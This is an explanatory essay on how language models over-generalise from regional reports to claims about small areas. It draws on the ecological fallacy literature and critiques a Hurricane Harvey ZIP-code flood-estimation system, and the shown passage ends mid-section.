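# Spatial over-generalisation by language models: from regional reports to claims about small areas

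## What a regional report says about one small area

Spatial over-generalisation is the error of claiming that something is true of a small area when the evidence describes only a larger area containing it. Both people and language models make this error. It does the most harm when someone acts on the claim, for instance when deciding which neighbourhood to send rescue boats to.

In an invented case, a county has 40 ZIP codes (US postal codes) of equal size. After a storm, an emergency manager gives a language model a news headline, a post by the county sheriff and a message from a resident. All three contain the words "flooding across the county", and none names a street or a district. The manager asks how badly one ZIP code flooded. The model answers that it flooded badly, with about 40% of its land under water.

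Nobody in this story has looked at that ZIP code. The headline, the post and the message are regional reports, meaning statements about a city, county or larger area that don't specify which parts they cover. The ZIP code is the small area. The granularity of a claim or a piece of evidence is the size of the smallest area it distinguishes, and the answer has a finer granularity than the evidence.

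### Three readings of "flooding across the county"

A report that a county flooded could mean that water stood somewhere in the county, that the average part of it flooded to some degree, or that every part did. The wording does not show which the writer meant, and only the last meaning implies that a particular ZIP code flooded.

If any part of the region flooded, between one and all 40 of its ZIP codes flooded. A ZIP code chosen without regard to damage therefore had a 2.5% to 100% chance of flooding.

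If 20% of the county's land lay under water, any one of its 40 ZIP codes could still be anywhere from 0 to 100% flooded. Every ZIP code might be one-fifth flooded, or eight might be wholly submerged and the other 32 dry. The average does limit how many can be badly flooded. If the mean flooded share is *m*, then at most a fraction *m*/*t* of the ZIP codes can have a flooded share of *t* or more. Here, at most 0.20/0.50 = 40% of the ZIP codes, or 16 of the 40, can be at least half under water.

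The report shows that this ZIP code flooded only if it means that every part of the region flooded, and even then it doesn't show how much. A reporter is also least likely to have grounds for that reading, since somebody would have had to check all 40 ZIP codes. Logicians call the step from the whole to each part the fallacy of division. The ecological fallacy, a related and better-known error in statistics, concerns relationships between group averages.

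Having three reports instead of one changes little. Further reports make it more certain that the county flooded, but they bear on the ZIP code only if people would have been less likely to write them had that ZIP code stayed dry. In the notation of Bayes' rule, with *F* for "this ZIP code flooded" and *R* for the reports:

odds(*F* given *R*) = odds(*F*) × P(*R* given *F*) / P(*R* given not *F*)

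Once it is clear that the county flooded, the last fraction is close to 1, because one ZIP code in 40 hardly affects what people write about the county. The reports therefore raise the estimate for the ZIP code from its ordinary-day level to the county's rate, but no higher.

That lift is informative, and a manager with no better evidence should use it. Statisticians would call it a prior, meaning a starting estimate that local evidence then revises. An answer goes wrong if it presents the starting estimate as something learned about the ZIP code itself.

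### What can be wrong with a local answer

The model's central estimate can be wrong, for example 40% when the truth is 5%. A flood map shows this error. Over many ZIP codes, researchers usually summarise it as the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimate and truth, regardless of direction.

The answer can also understate uncertainty. If a model writes "between 35% and 45%" when the county's ZIP codes range from 0 to 90%, its range is far too narrow, even if 40% was the best single guess available. Detecting this requires checking many answers, not just one against one ZIP code's flood map, and counting how often the true value fell inside the stated range.

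The answer can also present an inference as an observation, such as "Residents of the ZIP code reported water in their homes" when no residents did. Comparing the answer with a flood map will not catch this, because the estimate of flooding may still be correct. Someone has to compare the answer with the documents behind it. This fault is arguably the most harmful in practice, because it makes the area seem to have been checked already. A manager who reads "about 40%, judging only from county-wide reports" can see that a drone flight would be useful. The invented reports make the flight seem unnecessary, and if a colleague later files the answer with the other reports, the next reader will find what looks like local evidence.

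*CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) describes a system that estimated flooding in Houston by ZIP code. It lists "regional over-generalization" among the system's weaknesses and concedes that the model's stated confidence has no statistical basis. Epidemiologists met a similar problem earlier, when phone records and geotagged posts gave them data with very exact locations. *Mind the scales* (Lee, Asher and colleagues, 2016) warned health officials against confusing spatial precision with spatial accuracy. An answer for a five-digit ZIP code is precise, but whether it is accurate depends on where it came from.

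### Stored knowledge and supplied documents

A language model can draw on two kinds of material. One is the knowledge it acquired in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of text well. In the process, the model also learns associations with place names, such as which district is rich, which is low-lying and near the river, and which has a bad reputation. The weights contain no reliable record of where an association came from or how old it is.

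A model can also use information contained in the request itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds the best matches to the request, and the model writes its answer from them. This keeps answers current, but Perez (2026) points out in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* that the standard method ranks passages by how closely their text resembles the question, whereas the information that matters for a place depends on what is near it and within reach. A question about flooding in one ZIP code will therefore readily retrieve regional reports about flooding in the county, because they are on the same topic.

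Models also do not always stick to the evidence they are given. Perez gave sixteen configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a short brief of computed facts about the walkable surroundings of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi. Each test included a false premise that the brief contradicted. How well a model resisted the premise depended more on its family and generation than on its size. Perez labelled each claim by its correctness and by its source, either the brief or the model's training. This is useful because a claim can be true but have no support in the brief, and a test that checks only for truth will pass it. However, the briefs described the area in question, so the experiment measures faithfulness to supplied evidence and does not test inferences from a region to a small area.

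A language model's stored associations can distort its answer about a small area even without a regional report. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) compares language models' safety judgments for city neighbourhoods with the same violent-crime rate but different demographics. Across 28 such pairs in Los Angeles, all seven models showed the same bias. For two neighbourhoods with equal crime and household income, the gap in judged safety was about as wide as the gap that crime alone produced between the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods. Extra documents do not reliably make up for weak local knowledge either. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), web search did not consistently reduce how much a model invented about city neighbourhoods.

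A model asked about the flooded ZIP code may therefore base its answer on the county reports, the place's reputation, or both. The answer looks the same in each case, so an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed to separate their effects.

### Who reports, and from where

The three reports probably don't represent the county fairly, though the example has so far assumed they do. News crews drive to the deepest water, and people on dry streets have no flooding to post about, so the reports together overstate flooding on the typical street. They also come disproportionately from places where people report a lot for reasons unrelated to flooding. Lee and colleagues note that social media sites where users volunteer their location have more users per head, and better information, in cities than in the countryside. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (2026) cites research in which White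 users were overrepresented in disaster-related Twitter discussion, while Hispanic and Black users were significantly underrepresented.

The best evidence on how places differ comes from 311, the phone and online service that residents of many American cities use to report non-emergency problems. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) studied reports of street flooding in New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021 in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*. After about four hours, residents had reported flooding in only 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts (areas of a few thousand people). Some of the other tracts were dry and some had flooded without anyone reporting it, but the two look identical in the records.

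To separate whether a tract flooded from whether anyone reported it, Agostini and colleagues gave each tract a hidden state, flooded or not, which tends to match its neighbours' states. Each tract also has a reporting rate, *ψ*, which is the probability that someone reports a flood there if the tract floods. They assumed that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. Using reports from three storms, they estimated rates ranging from near 0.1 to 0.9 across tracts, with higher rates where more residents were white and more households owned their homes.

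A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a tract had probability *p* of flooding before anyone checked for reports, then after silence the probability is

*p*(1 − *ψ*) / [*p*(1 − *ψ*) + 1 − *p*]

If a tract is as likely as not to have flooded, silence from it lowers the probability of a flood to 9% when *ψ* is 0.9, but only to 47% when *ψ* is 0.1. In the second case, silence is almost no evidence against a flood.

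The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Agostini and colleagues had no map of the true floods, so they could test their model only on later reports, and a version with a single reporting rate for the whole city ranked the tracts about equally well on that test. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) gives stronger evidence that reporting is unequal. It covers more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments, and uses repeated reports of the same incident to estimate how quickly people report a problem known to exist. People in some neighbourhoods reported incidents three times as quickly as people in others, even after allowing for the type of incident.

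Selecting reports by category label shrinks the sample further. In *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (2022), only 407 of 1,615 flood-related 311 reports during Tropical Storm Imelda were labelled "Flooding". The rest were filed under drainage, storm debris and crisis cleanup.

In the invented ZIP code example, this means the county's reports may not give a good figure even for the county. Collecting more reports won't help much if they keep coming from the same districts that report the most. The bias can go in either direction, since a badly flooded place may have lost power and phone service and send no reports.

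### Counties, ZIP codes, tracts and block groups

American researchers mostly work with the units of the census and the post office, which do not all fit inside one another. The county is the primary legal division of most states. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary*, a census tract is a subdivision of a county with between 1,200 and 8,000 people, ideally about 4,000. Each tract consists of one or more block groups, which generally have 600 to 3,000 people. Block groups never cross tract boundaries, so the populations of a tract's block groups add up to the tract's population. Block groups consist of blocks, which in a city are often pieces of land with a street on each side.

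Unlike other small areas, a ZIP code has no boundary on the ground. It is a set of delivery routes, recorded as a list of addresses, and the postal service introduced the system in 1963 to organise deliveries. To map ZIP codes, the Census Bureau gives each block the ZIP code that most of its addresses have, then joins blocks that share a code. *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*, from the U.S. Census Bureau, describes the resulting areas as generalised representations. One of these areas can consist of separate pieces or stand for a single institution's address, and some ZIP codes have no such area at all. A sentence like "40% of this ZIP code flooded" therefore describes an approximate area, whose edges can cut through a block group.

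Conditions can vary within a census tract, even though tracts are small. Johnson's *Census-tract aggregation systematically and inequitably understates urban heat exposure* tested this for heat in 54 US metropolitan areas with 186.8 million residents. The temperatures come from Landsat satellites, which measure the heat of surfaces such as roofs and asphalt, so the study involves no language model and no reporting bias. Johnson sorted blocks into five classes from coolest to hottest, did the same for tracts by their average temperature, and counted the people whose block and tract differed by at least 2 °C.

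About 12.8 million people, 6.8% of the total, lived on a block in the hottest fifth but in a tract classified as cooler. The share ranged from 1.1% in Los Angeles to 16.5% in Raleigh, North Carolina. In the typical metropolitan area, non-white residents were 1.46 times as likely as white residents to live on such a block. Across all five classes, the tract figure understated the heat for 37.8 million people and overstated it for 7.6 million.

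That lopsidedness comes partly from the averaging method. A plain average over a tract's land gives woods and parks, where few people live, as much weight as an equal area of housing. When Johnson weighted the average by population, the 12.8 million fell to 7.9 million. Randomly drawn tracts of similar size did no better than the real ones in any of the 54 areas. Using block groups, which are smaller than tracts, helped somewhat, but 8.6 million people on the hottest blocks still had a figure that was too cool.

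## Robinson's 1950 census study and the limits of the comparison

Social scientists were reasoning from large units to smaller ones long before language models existed. Census offices and election boards publish totals for areas, but researchers mostly want to know about the people who live there. In the first half of the twentieth century, many researchers therefore correlated the area totals and treated the result as a fact about people, including in studies of how women voted, juvenile delinquency and birth rates. Statisticians now call the mistake of inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among group averages the ecological fallacy. "Ecological" here means that the data describe areas.

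Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) made the mistake famous. It shows, with exact counts, how badly a true statement about areas can mislead people about what is inside those areas. It does not measure spatial over-generalisation directly, because it makes no claims about individual towns or neighbourhoods. Later work on the same problem provides the mathematics for calculating how far a regional figure limits the figure for one part of the region.

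### Race, birthplace and literacy in 1930

Robinson used the 1930 US census, which covered about 97 million people aged ten and over, to study how illiteracy was related to race and to foreign birth. Robinson measured each relationship with a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is 0 when two things have no linear relationship, and calculated it across individuals, the 48 states, and the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of states such as New England. The state and division correlations used percentages, such as the percentage of a state's people who were illiterate.

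| Correlation of illiteracy with | Nine divisions | 48 states | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

In the first row, the area-level correlation has the right sign but is too large to describe individuals. Robinson's counts show that 16.3% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white people. The gap is large, but about 84% of Black people could read, so race was a poor guide to whether someone was literate. Anyone who read 0.946 as a correlation for individuals would have concluded that race almost determined literacy.

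The sign changes in the second row. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, so the correlation across individuals is positive. It is negative across states and divisions because immigrants had mostly settled in places where the native-born population was unusually literate. The illiteracy rate was 2.7% in New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific states, and 5.8% in the other five divisions, which include the whole South.

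Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and they corrected the state correlation for foreign birth from −0.53 to −0.46. The corrected figure still has the opposite sign to the individual correlation, so Robinson's argument still holds.

### Why the sign can flip

Robinson explained these results with a formula that connects three correlations. *T* is the total correlation across all individuals. *B* is the correlation between areas, calculated from their percentages and weighted by population. *W* is the correlation among people who live in the same area, pooled over all areas.

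The formula also needs a measure of how strongly each trait clusters by area. For the first trait, *η*₁² is the share of its variation that lies between areas. It is 0 if every area has the same percentage of immigrants, and 1 if each area consists entirely of immigrants or has none. The second trait has its own value, *η*₂². Then, rearranging Robinson's equation,

*T* = *η*₁ × *η*₂ × *B* + √(1 − *η*₁²) × √(1 − *η*₂²) × *W*

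The first term is the between-area part of the total correlation, and the second is the within-area part. The two parts can have opposite signs, and when the within-area part is larger in magnitude, the total has the same sign as that part.

An invented country with two regions of 1,000 people each shows how this happens. The north has 300 immigrants, of whom 18 are illiterate, and 700 natives, of whom 7 are. The south has 50 immigrants, of whom 5 are illiterate, and 950 natives, of whom 76 are. Immigrants are more often illiterate than natives in both regions and in the country as a whole (6.6% against 5.0%). But the north has far more immigrants and much less illiteracy (2.5% against 8.1%), and with only two regions, the correlation between the regional rates is exactly −1. Both traits cluster only weakly by region, so the between-area part contributes just −0.04 to the total correlation.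 The within-area part contributes +0.07, which makes the total +0.03.

A researcher who has only the regional percentages and populations can calculate *B*, both *η* values and therefore the between-area part, but not *W* or *T*. The percentages come from each region's total numbers of immigrants and illiterate people. They do not show how many people are both, and that number could vary without changing the totals. Robinson concluded that a correlation between areas cannot substitute for a correlation between individuals.

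The paper's own figures contradict Robinson's further argument that correlations are never stronger within fairly uniform groups than in the whole population, which would mean that area correlations usually exaggerate. The total correlation is +0.118 and the between-area part is negative, so the correlation within areas must be larger than 0.118. An area correlation can therefore exaggerate a relationship among people or reverse it, and the area data do not show which.

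The formula also explains why the correlation between race and illiteracy rises from 0.773 for states to 0.946 for divisions. Merging states into divisions averages out many of the differences between them, so both *η* values fall. Solving for *B* means dividing by those values, so *B* tends to grow. Geographers call this dependence on the size and boundaries of areas the modifiable areal unit problem.

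### How far a total limits its parts

In 1953, Duncan and Davis asked what area totals prove about groups within the area without further assumptions. Cho and Manski retell their example in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (2008). In 1940, Chicago had 409,853 employed women, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. If every employed nonwhite woman had been a domestic servant, 6,073 white women would still have been servants too. If no nonwhite woman had been one, all 33,674 servants would have been white. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women were therefore in domestic service. For employed nonwhite women, the same totals allow anything from 0 to 100%.

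This reasoning works equally well for land. Suppose that a share *p* of a region is flooded, and that one part of the region holds a fraction *w* of its land. Let *x* be the flooded share of that part and *y* the flooded share of everything else. Then

*p* = *w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

Since *y* must lie between 0 and 1, setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible *x* and setting it to 0 gives the largest:

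max(0, (*p* − (1 − *w*))/*w*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(1, *p*/*w*)

If 80% of a region is flooded and the part makes up half of it, then *p* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.5. The lower limit is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6 and the upper limit is 1, so at least 60% of the part is flooded. This result is useful, and stating it would not be over-generalising.

If 30% of the region is flooded and the part makes up 1% of it, then *p* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.01. The formulas give a negative number for the lower limit, which becomes 0, and 30 for the upper limit, which becomes 1. The part could therefore be completely dry, completely under water, or anything in between.

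The lower limit rises above 0 only if *p* is greater than 1 − *w*, and the upper limit falls below 1 only if *p* is less than *w*. For one of the 40 equal ZIP codes in the invented county, *w* is 0.025, so the county's figure narrows the range of possible values only if less than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of the county flooded. The smaller the area, the closer the regional figure must be to 0 or 100% to narrow the range. The method also needs a number for *p*, which "flooding across the county" doesn't provide.

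These limits are often too wide to be useful in practice, but they don't depend on disputable assumptions. They also show that collecting more data of the same kind may not help, because the gap in knowledge comes from the type of data. Cho and Manski point out that in voting data, each additional precinct (the area served by one polling place) adds one equation and two unknowns. Adding more county-wide reports about a storm has much the same weakness.

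Researchers can narrow the limits by adding assumptions. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, for example, assumes that a group's behaviour changes linearly with its share of the area's population. It tests this approach on 8,430 datasets for which the truth is known.

### Goodman's regression and King's method

Courts and political scientists usually want a single figure. American voting-rights cases, for instance, often depend on whether racial groups vote differently, but the ballot is secret and election boards publish only precinct totals. An analyst has to make some assumption to get a single figure from those totals.

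In the same year as Duncan and Davis, Goodman described one such assumption, that members of a group behave alike wherever they live. Cho and Manski apply it to two invented precincts. In one, 30% of voters are Black and the Democrat wins 60% of the vote. In the other, 45% are Black and the Democrat wins 51%. If Black voters support the Democrat at the same rate in both precincts, and white voters do too, the figures give two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is that 18% of Black voters and 78% of white voters chose the Democrat. With many precincts, the analyst can use the same assumption in a regression, fitting a straight line to the precinct figures and extending it to a precinct where everyone belongs to one group.

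The neighbourhood model, which Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, makes the opposite assumption, that how people vote depends on their precinct and not their race. Applied to the two precincts, it implies that about 54% of Black voters chose the Democrat. The vote totals are consistent with any figure from 0 to 100%, so the difference between 19% and 54% comes entirely from the assumptions. Freedman and colleagues proposed their model to show how much such assumptions determine the answer, not as a serious estimate. Goodman warned that the regression works only in very special circumstances.

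King's 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined Goodman's regression with the limits from Duncan and Davis. The limits keep every estimate within the range that the totals allow, whereas Goodman's regression alone can produce impossible results, such as negative support. King allowed a group's support for a candidate to vary from precinct to precinct, but assumed that the values cluster around one typical value in a bell curve cut off at 0 and 100%. He defended this assumption by arguing that officials usually draw areas around people with roughly similar patterns.

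In *If the Assumption Fits*, Cho (1998) objected that the assumptions of King's basic model often do not suit area data. An extended version can correct some of the problems, but Cho found it difficult to apply properly in most cases. Cho and Manski add that in simulations, King's method and ordinary regression gave almost identical results in the vast majority of cases. With either method, an estimate that is possible can still be wrong if white voters behave differently in places with many Black neighbours.

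### When such inference works

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) sets out the conditions under which an analyst can trust estimates of this kind. It illustrates the danger with the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina, where a naive regression would suggest that Black voters preferred him. Yet in a survey of voters in the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents reported voting for Wallace. The North Carolina pattern arose because white voters there supported Wallace more strongly where more Black people lived.

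Kuriwaki and McCartan propose a weaker version of Goodman's condition. Among areas alike in measured characteristics, such as income or distance from a city, a group's average behaviour must not depend on its share of the population or on the size of the area. An analyst who has measured the right characteristics can then recover the group's average, provided the areas still differ enough in racial make-up. For the Wallace vote, comparing counties with similar shares of enslaved people in 1860 would make the condition more believable, but that share tracks the modern Black share so closely that little variation in the Black share would be left to estimate from.

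Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on data where the truth is known. All of them tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote and to underestimate how many people split their votes between parties. An earlier version of the paper gives figures for North Carolina, whose voter file records each person's race and party. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54 percentage points, while King's method estimated 72.

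Those are statewide averages, but a question about one ZIP code is closer to a question about one precinct. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that area totals cannot determine a group's behaviour in a single area without further assumptions, however many areas an analyst has. The earlier version also cites a 2015 study by de Benedictis-Kessner, who compared precinct estimates with voter files in five states. King's method was off by around 15 percentage points on average, and Goodman's regression by over 68. Limiting impossible estimates to the range from 0 to 100% reduced Goodman's error to 25 points. Even specialised methods with exact totals from many precincts can therefore be far off for a single precinct.

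### Does the comparison hold for language models?

Robinson described a mistake about the relationship between two traits, such as birthplace and literacy. When a model answers a question about one ZIP code, it usually states a level ("40% of it is under water") or an event ("it flooded") that was reported for the whole county. The usual error involves only one trait, so it is closer to the fallacy of division.

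A county's flood figure is a reasonable starting estimate for a ZIP code because the flooded shares of the ZIP codes, weighted by land area, must average out to the county's share. If a model gives every ZIP code the correct county figure, its overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly. A correlation between counties is a poor starting point for a claim about people because it offers no such guarantee. Anyone who applied Robinson's negative correlation between areas to individual immigrants would have the direction wrong for the country as a whole.

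Individual answers can still be far off. In the earlier example, 20% of the county was flooded because eight of its 40 ZIP codes were submerged and 32 were dry. A model that answered "20%" for every ZIP code would have a mean absolute error of 32 percentage points. A model that called every ZIP code dry would have a lower error, 20 points, but would miss every flood. The errors also cancel only if someone asks about every ZIP code. In practice, managers ask mostly about the places that already worry them.

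The available data also differ. Robinson had exact percentages for every state, and Goodman's regression compares many areas. The emergency manager has a few vague reports about one county, from people who may not represent it, and cannot fit a regression to them. Better estimates would require at least some measurements from small areas, which is where small-area estimation starts.

The problem of missing information does carry over from Robinson's study. Data about a whole do not determine the values for its parts, whether the parts are groups of people or pieces of land, and the limits from Duncan and Davis apply to both. Cho and Manski group both problems under "cross-level inference", which covers any case in which someone wants an answer at a finer level than the data, including the use of state data to learn about counties. By that broad definition, the model's error about the ZIP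 code belongs to the same family as the error Robinson described, even though it is not an ecological fallacy in the strict sense.

Applying a county's figure to a ZIP code also requires an assumption. A language model that does this treats all parts of the county as alike, just as the neighbourhood model treats all voters in a precinct as alike. The assumption may be acceptable if the answer states it. Robinson complained that researchers who substituted area correlations for individual ones did so "tacitly rather than explicitly", and a language model does the same when it writes "about 40%" without adding that the figure describes the county.

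Language models could also commit the ecological fallacy in its strict form. Suppose a report shows that poorer counties in a state flooded more than richer ones, and a model concludes that the poorer ZIP codes in one coastal county flooded more than the richer ones. The poorer counties may lie along an inland river, while the coastal county's most expensive houses stand on the waterfront. The relationship would then be reversed inside the coastal county, much as it was for immigrants and literacy. Testers would miss this mistake if they asked only how badly one place flooded. They would have to ask the model to compare places or groups of people.

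### Who has made the comparison

Geographers extended Robinson's warning to machine learning before chatbots became common. In *Big Issues for Big Data*, Brunsdon and Comber (2020) wrote that the ecological fallacy "will not go away" just because someone applies an advanced algorithm to data that describe whole areas. They were writing about data analysis in general and did not test language models.

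*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, a review by Subramanian and Jain (2026), extends the concern to language models used in geographic information systems, the software that planners and emergency services use to store and analyse maps. Subramanian and Jain warn that a model's explanations can confuse variation between neighbourhoods with larger trends, and so hide differences that matter for health services and infrastructure. One cause they describe is a mismatch of scale, in which a model learns from regional material and then gives confident advice about a neighbourhood. They also note that a ranking of "hotspots" can change when an analyst replaces census tracts with block groups. A model that describes only one ranking makes the result of that choice look like a fact about the city.

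Subramanian and Jain present this as a plausible risk but did not measure it. They classify their examples as hypothetical extensions of an established mechanism. The mismatch they describe also concerns what a model learned in training, not a county-wide report included in the request.

Subramanian and Jain's review drew on 52 sources and covered literature up to January 2026. They found no study there of how a model's answers change when a prompt names a different spatial scale or type of area. They recommend that systems state which areas a result describes, and that designers restrict claims about smaller areas unless someone has checked the system at that scale. Geographers have established ways to test whether a result depends on the choice of areas, but the review found little evidence from real deployments on whether such safeguards work when a language model writes the answer.

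## Hurricane Harvey: flood estimates for single ZIP codes

Xiao and colleagues, who made CrisiSense-RAG, asked language models almost the same question as the manager in the invented county, but about a real storm. Hurricane Harvey reached the Texas coast on 25 August 2017 and then moved very slowly over the Houston area. *Immediate Report* (Lindner, 2017), a memorandum for the Harris County flood control district, put the four-day rainfall at 25 to 47 inches across the county, which contains most of Houston. Xiao and colleagues gave the models tweets, calls to the city and other records of the storm, and asked what percentage of one ZIP code's land had flooded. They compared each answer with a federal flood map.

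The first of the paper's two versions includes a clear case of spatial over-generalisation, in which a model based its figure for one ZIP code on tweets about Houston as a whole. The revised version uses different prompts, example cases and ZIP codes for the main scores. Neither version isolates the effect of regional reports, because the models received them alongside local reports, rainfall figures and aerial photographs. The direct evidence of the error is therefore limited to a few cases in which readers can compare the model's written reasoning with the material it received.

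### From a ZIP code to a percentage

The study area has 207 ZIP codes in and around Houston. Xiao and colleagues started with about 24 million tweets. They removed retweets, spam, and tweets with words from a list of unwanted subjects such as music and sport, and kept only those with a storm word such as "flood", "rescue" or "bayou". That left 458,453 tweets. They added 26,107 calls to Houston's 311 line, readings from the county's rain gauges, and 3,507 aerial photographs. They also included each ZIP code's average loss in federally declared disasters from 2010 to 2016, as a guide to which places tend to flood. The 311 calls came from only 125 ZIP codes, so at least 82 of the 207 had none.

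The system ranks tweets by how well their text matches the query rather than by location, because fewer than 1% of tweets carry coordinates. It makes one ranking by shared keywords and another by similarity of meaning, then merges them by adding up 1/(60 + *r*) for each tweet, where *r* is the tweet's place in each ranking. A tweet that is third in both rankings scores 2/63, or 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for a tweet that is first in one and tenth in the other. Another model then re-sorts the top 20 candidates. No step measures the distance between the ZIP code and the place a tweet describes.

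The system selects photographs whose centre lies inside the ZIP code. If there are too few, it widens the search to 5 km and then to 30 km. A circle with a radius of 30 km covers about 2,800 square kilometres, or 60% of the area of Harris County, so the widest search can return a photograph that shows no part of the ZIP code.

One language model then makes two estimates of the flooded share, one from the texts and rainfall and the other from the photographs, and a fixed formula combines them. The text estimate gets about 75% of the weight if the photographs strongly confirm flooding, and about 80% if they partly confirm it. If they show no flooding, the formula ignores them. Xiao and colleagues chose this rule because the photographs date from 31 August, three or four days after the flood peaked, when most of the water had drained from the streets, so a street that looks dry in a photograph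 may have flooded earlier. But the rule also discards evidence that could have contradicted an estimate drawn from tweets about Houston in general. For example, if the text estimate is 75% flooded and the photographs show dry ground everywhere, the final estimate is still 75%.

The published formula does not fit one of the published results. For ZIP code 77040, the revised version gives a text estimate of 35%, a photograph estimate of 60% and a combined answer of 45.1%, which is exactly the true value. The formula gives photographs at most 30% of the weight, so the combined answer could be no higher than 42.5% (0.70 × 35 + 0.30 × 60). That would still have been a good answer, but either the formula or one of the figures must differ from what the system used.

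The true values are themselves estimates, taken from a flood map by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to HydroShare (2023), an archive of water data, FEMA's analysts interpolated between high-water marks and combined the result with ground elevations to get a depth for every 3-metre cell. The flood control district was collecting its marks along channels, but Lindner noted that intense rain had also flooded large areas well away from creeks and bayous (the slow rivers that drain Houston), so the map may miss some of that water. This could explain an error of five points, but the model is a much more likely source of an error of 50 points.

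### Tweets about Houston, answers about one ZIP code

In the first version, tweets about flooding across Houston led the model to estimate that 75.0% of ZIP code 77494 had flooded, 46 percentage points more than the flood map shows (28.7%). The tweets supported a regional figure, which the model applied to a single ZIP code. An estimate of 75% would have been reasonable for Harris County as a whole, since Lindner estimated that up to 1.5 feet of water had covered nearly 70% of its land.

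The model also treated 77494 as part of Harris County, but most of it is in neighbouring Fort Bend County. The Texas Legislative Council's *ZIP Codes by District* (2025) places 75.0% of the ZIP code's 2020 population, or 97,793 people, in one Fort Bend state House district. The county's total share could be higher, because its other districts may contain more of the ZIP code. City-Data gives 88.9% for Fort Bend, 6.6% for Harris and 4.5% for Waller County, and *ZIP Code 77494*, a page in a commercial directory, also assigns it mainly to Fort Bend. Tweets about the wider Houston area include the ZIP code, but even a report of standing water in every part of Harris County would not have covered most of it.

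The same kind of reasoning gave an estimate of 25.0% for ZIP code 77447, where the true figure was 30.5%, and Xiao and colleagues classed that case as a success. The estimate was close, but it depended on regional evidence, as the estimate for 77494 did. Scoring only the number will therefore reward this reasoning for 77447 and penalise it for 77494.

The published cases also don't show why the model estimated 25% for one place and 75% for the other. If the two answers had been swapped, 77494 would have been the success, with an error under 4 percentage points, and 77447 the failure, with an error over 44. Rainfall, stored associations with the two places, or chance variation between runs could explain the difference. Tweets about Houston in general can't, because they apply equally to both places.

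Xiao and colleagues also counted ZIP code 77067 as a success. The system found no 311 calls for it and had no usable photographs, and its rain reading of 0.0 inches dated from 10 September, after the storm. Several tweets gave the address of a hurricane relief centre there, from which the model inferred that "a notable portion of the area was affected by flooding". That may be true, but a relief centre needs a dry building that people can reach, and this one may have served people from elsewhere. The tweets are local evidence of where help was available, which may not be where it flooded.

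In ZIP code 77061, the model made the reverse error by putting too much weight on local evidence. A single resident's "not flooded" tweet led it to estimate that 0.5% of the ZIP code had flooded, when the actual figure was 57.3%. This miss of almost 57 points was larger than the one in 77494. If 57% of a ZIP code floods, a spot chosen at random still has a 43% chance of staying dry, compared with 90% if only a tenth of the ZIP code floods. One dry household therefore only about doubles the odds that the ZIP code is mostly dry. Telling the model to ignore regional reports and trust local ones would not have helped here. The model should have started from the regional estimate and adjusted it only slightly.

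### How regional tweets acquired a ZIP code

To check their retrieval, Xiao and colleagues examined all 4,140 tweets that the system retrieved for the 207 ZIP codes, 20 for each. They found storm-related words in 99.7% of them, but they had already filtered the collection for such words. Only 60.0% named a street or neighbourhood. The other 1,656, an average of eight per ZIP code, did not. The check also did not require the named place to be in the right ZIP code, and Xiao and colleagues concede that a tweet about one neighbourhood may be retrieved as evidence for an adjacent one.

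In the first version, the prompt attached the queried ZIP code to every snippet and described the snippets as relevant. A tweet about flooding in Houston would have reached the model labelled "ZIP 77494". A person given messages labelled this way would probably also take them for local reports.

The 77494 case is weaker evidence about language models than it first seems, because the pipeline had labelled regional reports as local before the model read them. The case therefore does not show what the model would have done with accurate labels. It is good evidence of how such a system can fail. The designers matched tweets by topic and then labelled them by place, without checking that the tweets were about that place.

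The revised version separates tweets that the system has tied to the ZIP code, labelled "Verified ZIP", from regional ones, labelled "Content Relevant". This is a step towards the obvious remedy of labelling each report with the area it covers. But Xiao and colleagues added a note that the regional tweets confirm flooding across Harris County "including this ZIP", and their instructions for the full system still described all the tweets and calls as relevant to the queried location.

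### A minimum of 15%

For runs without photographs, Xiao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt that ranks the evidence. Tweets and 311 calls from the ZIP code come first, followed by rainfall, regional tweets and the area's flood history. This ranking alone would discourage the mistake in 77494. But the prompt also tells the model that regional tweets are "evidence that flooding occurred in every Harris County ZIP", and that it must cite them and not dismiss them as too general. The model must put the flooded share at 15% or more if such tweets are present, and it may not answer 0% where at least 20 inches of rain fell.

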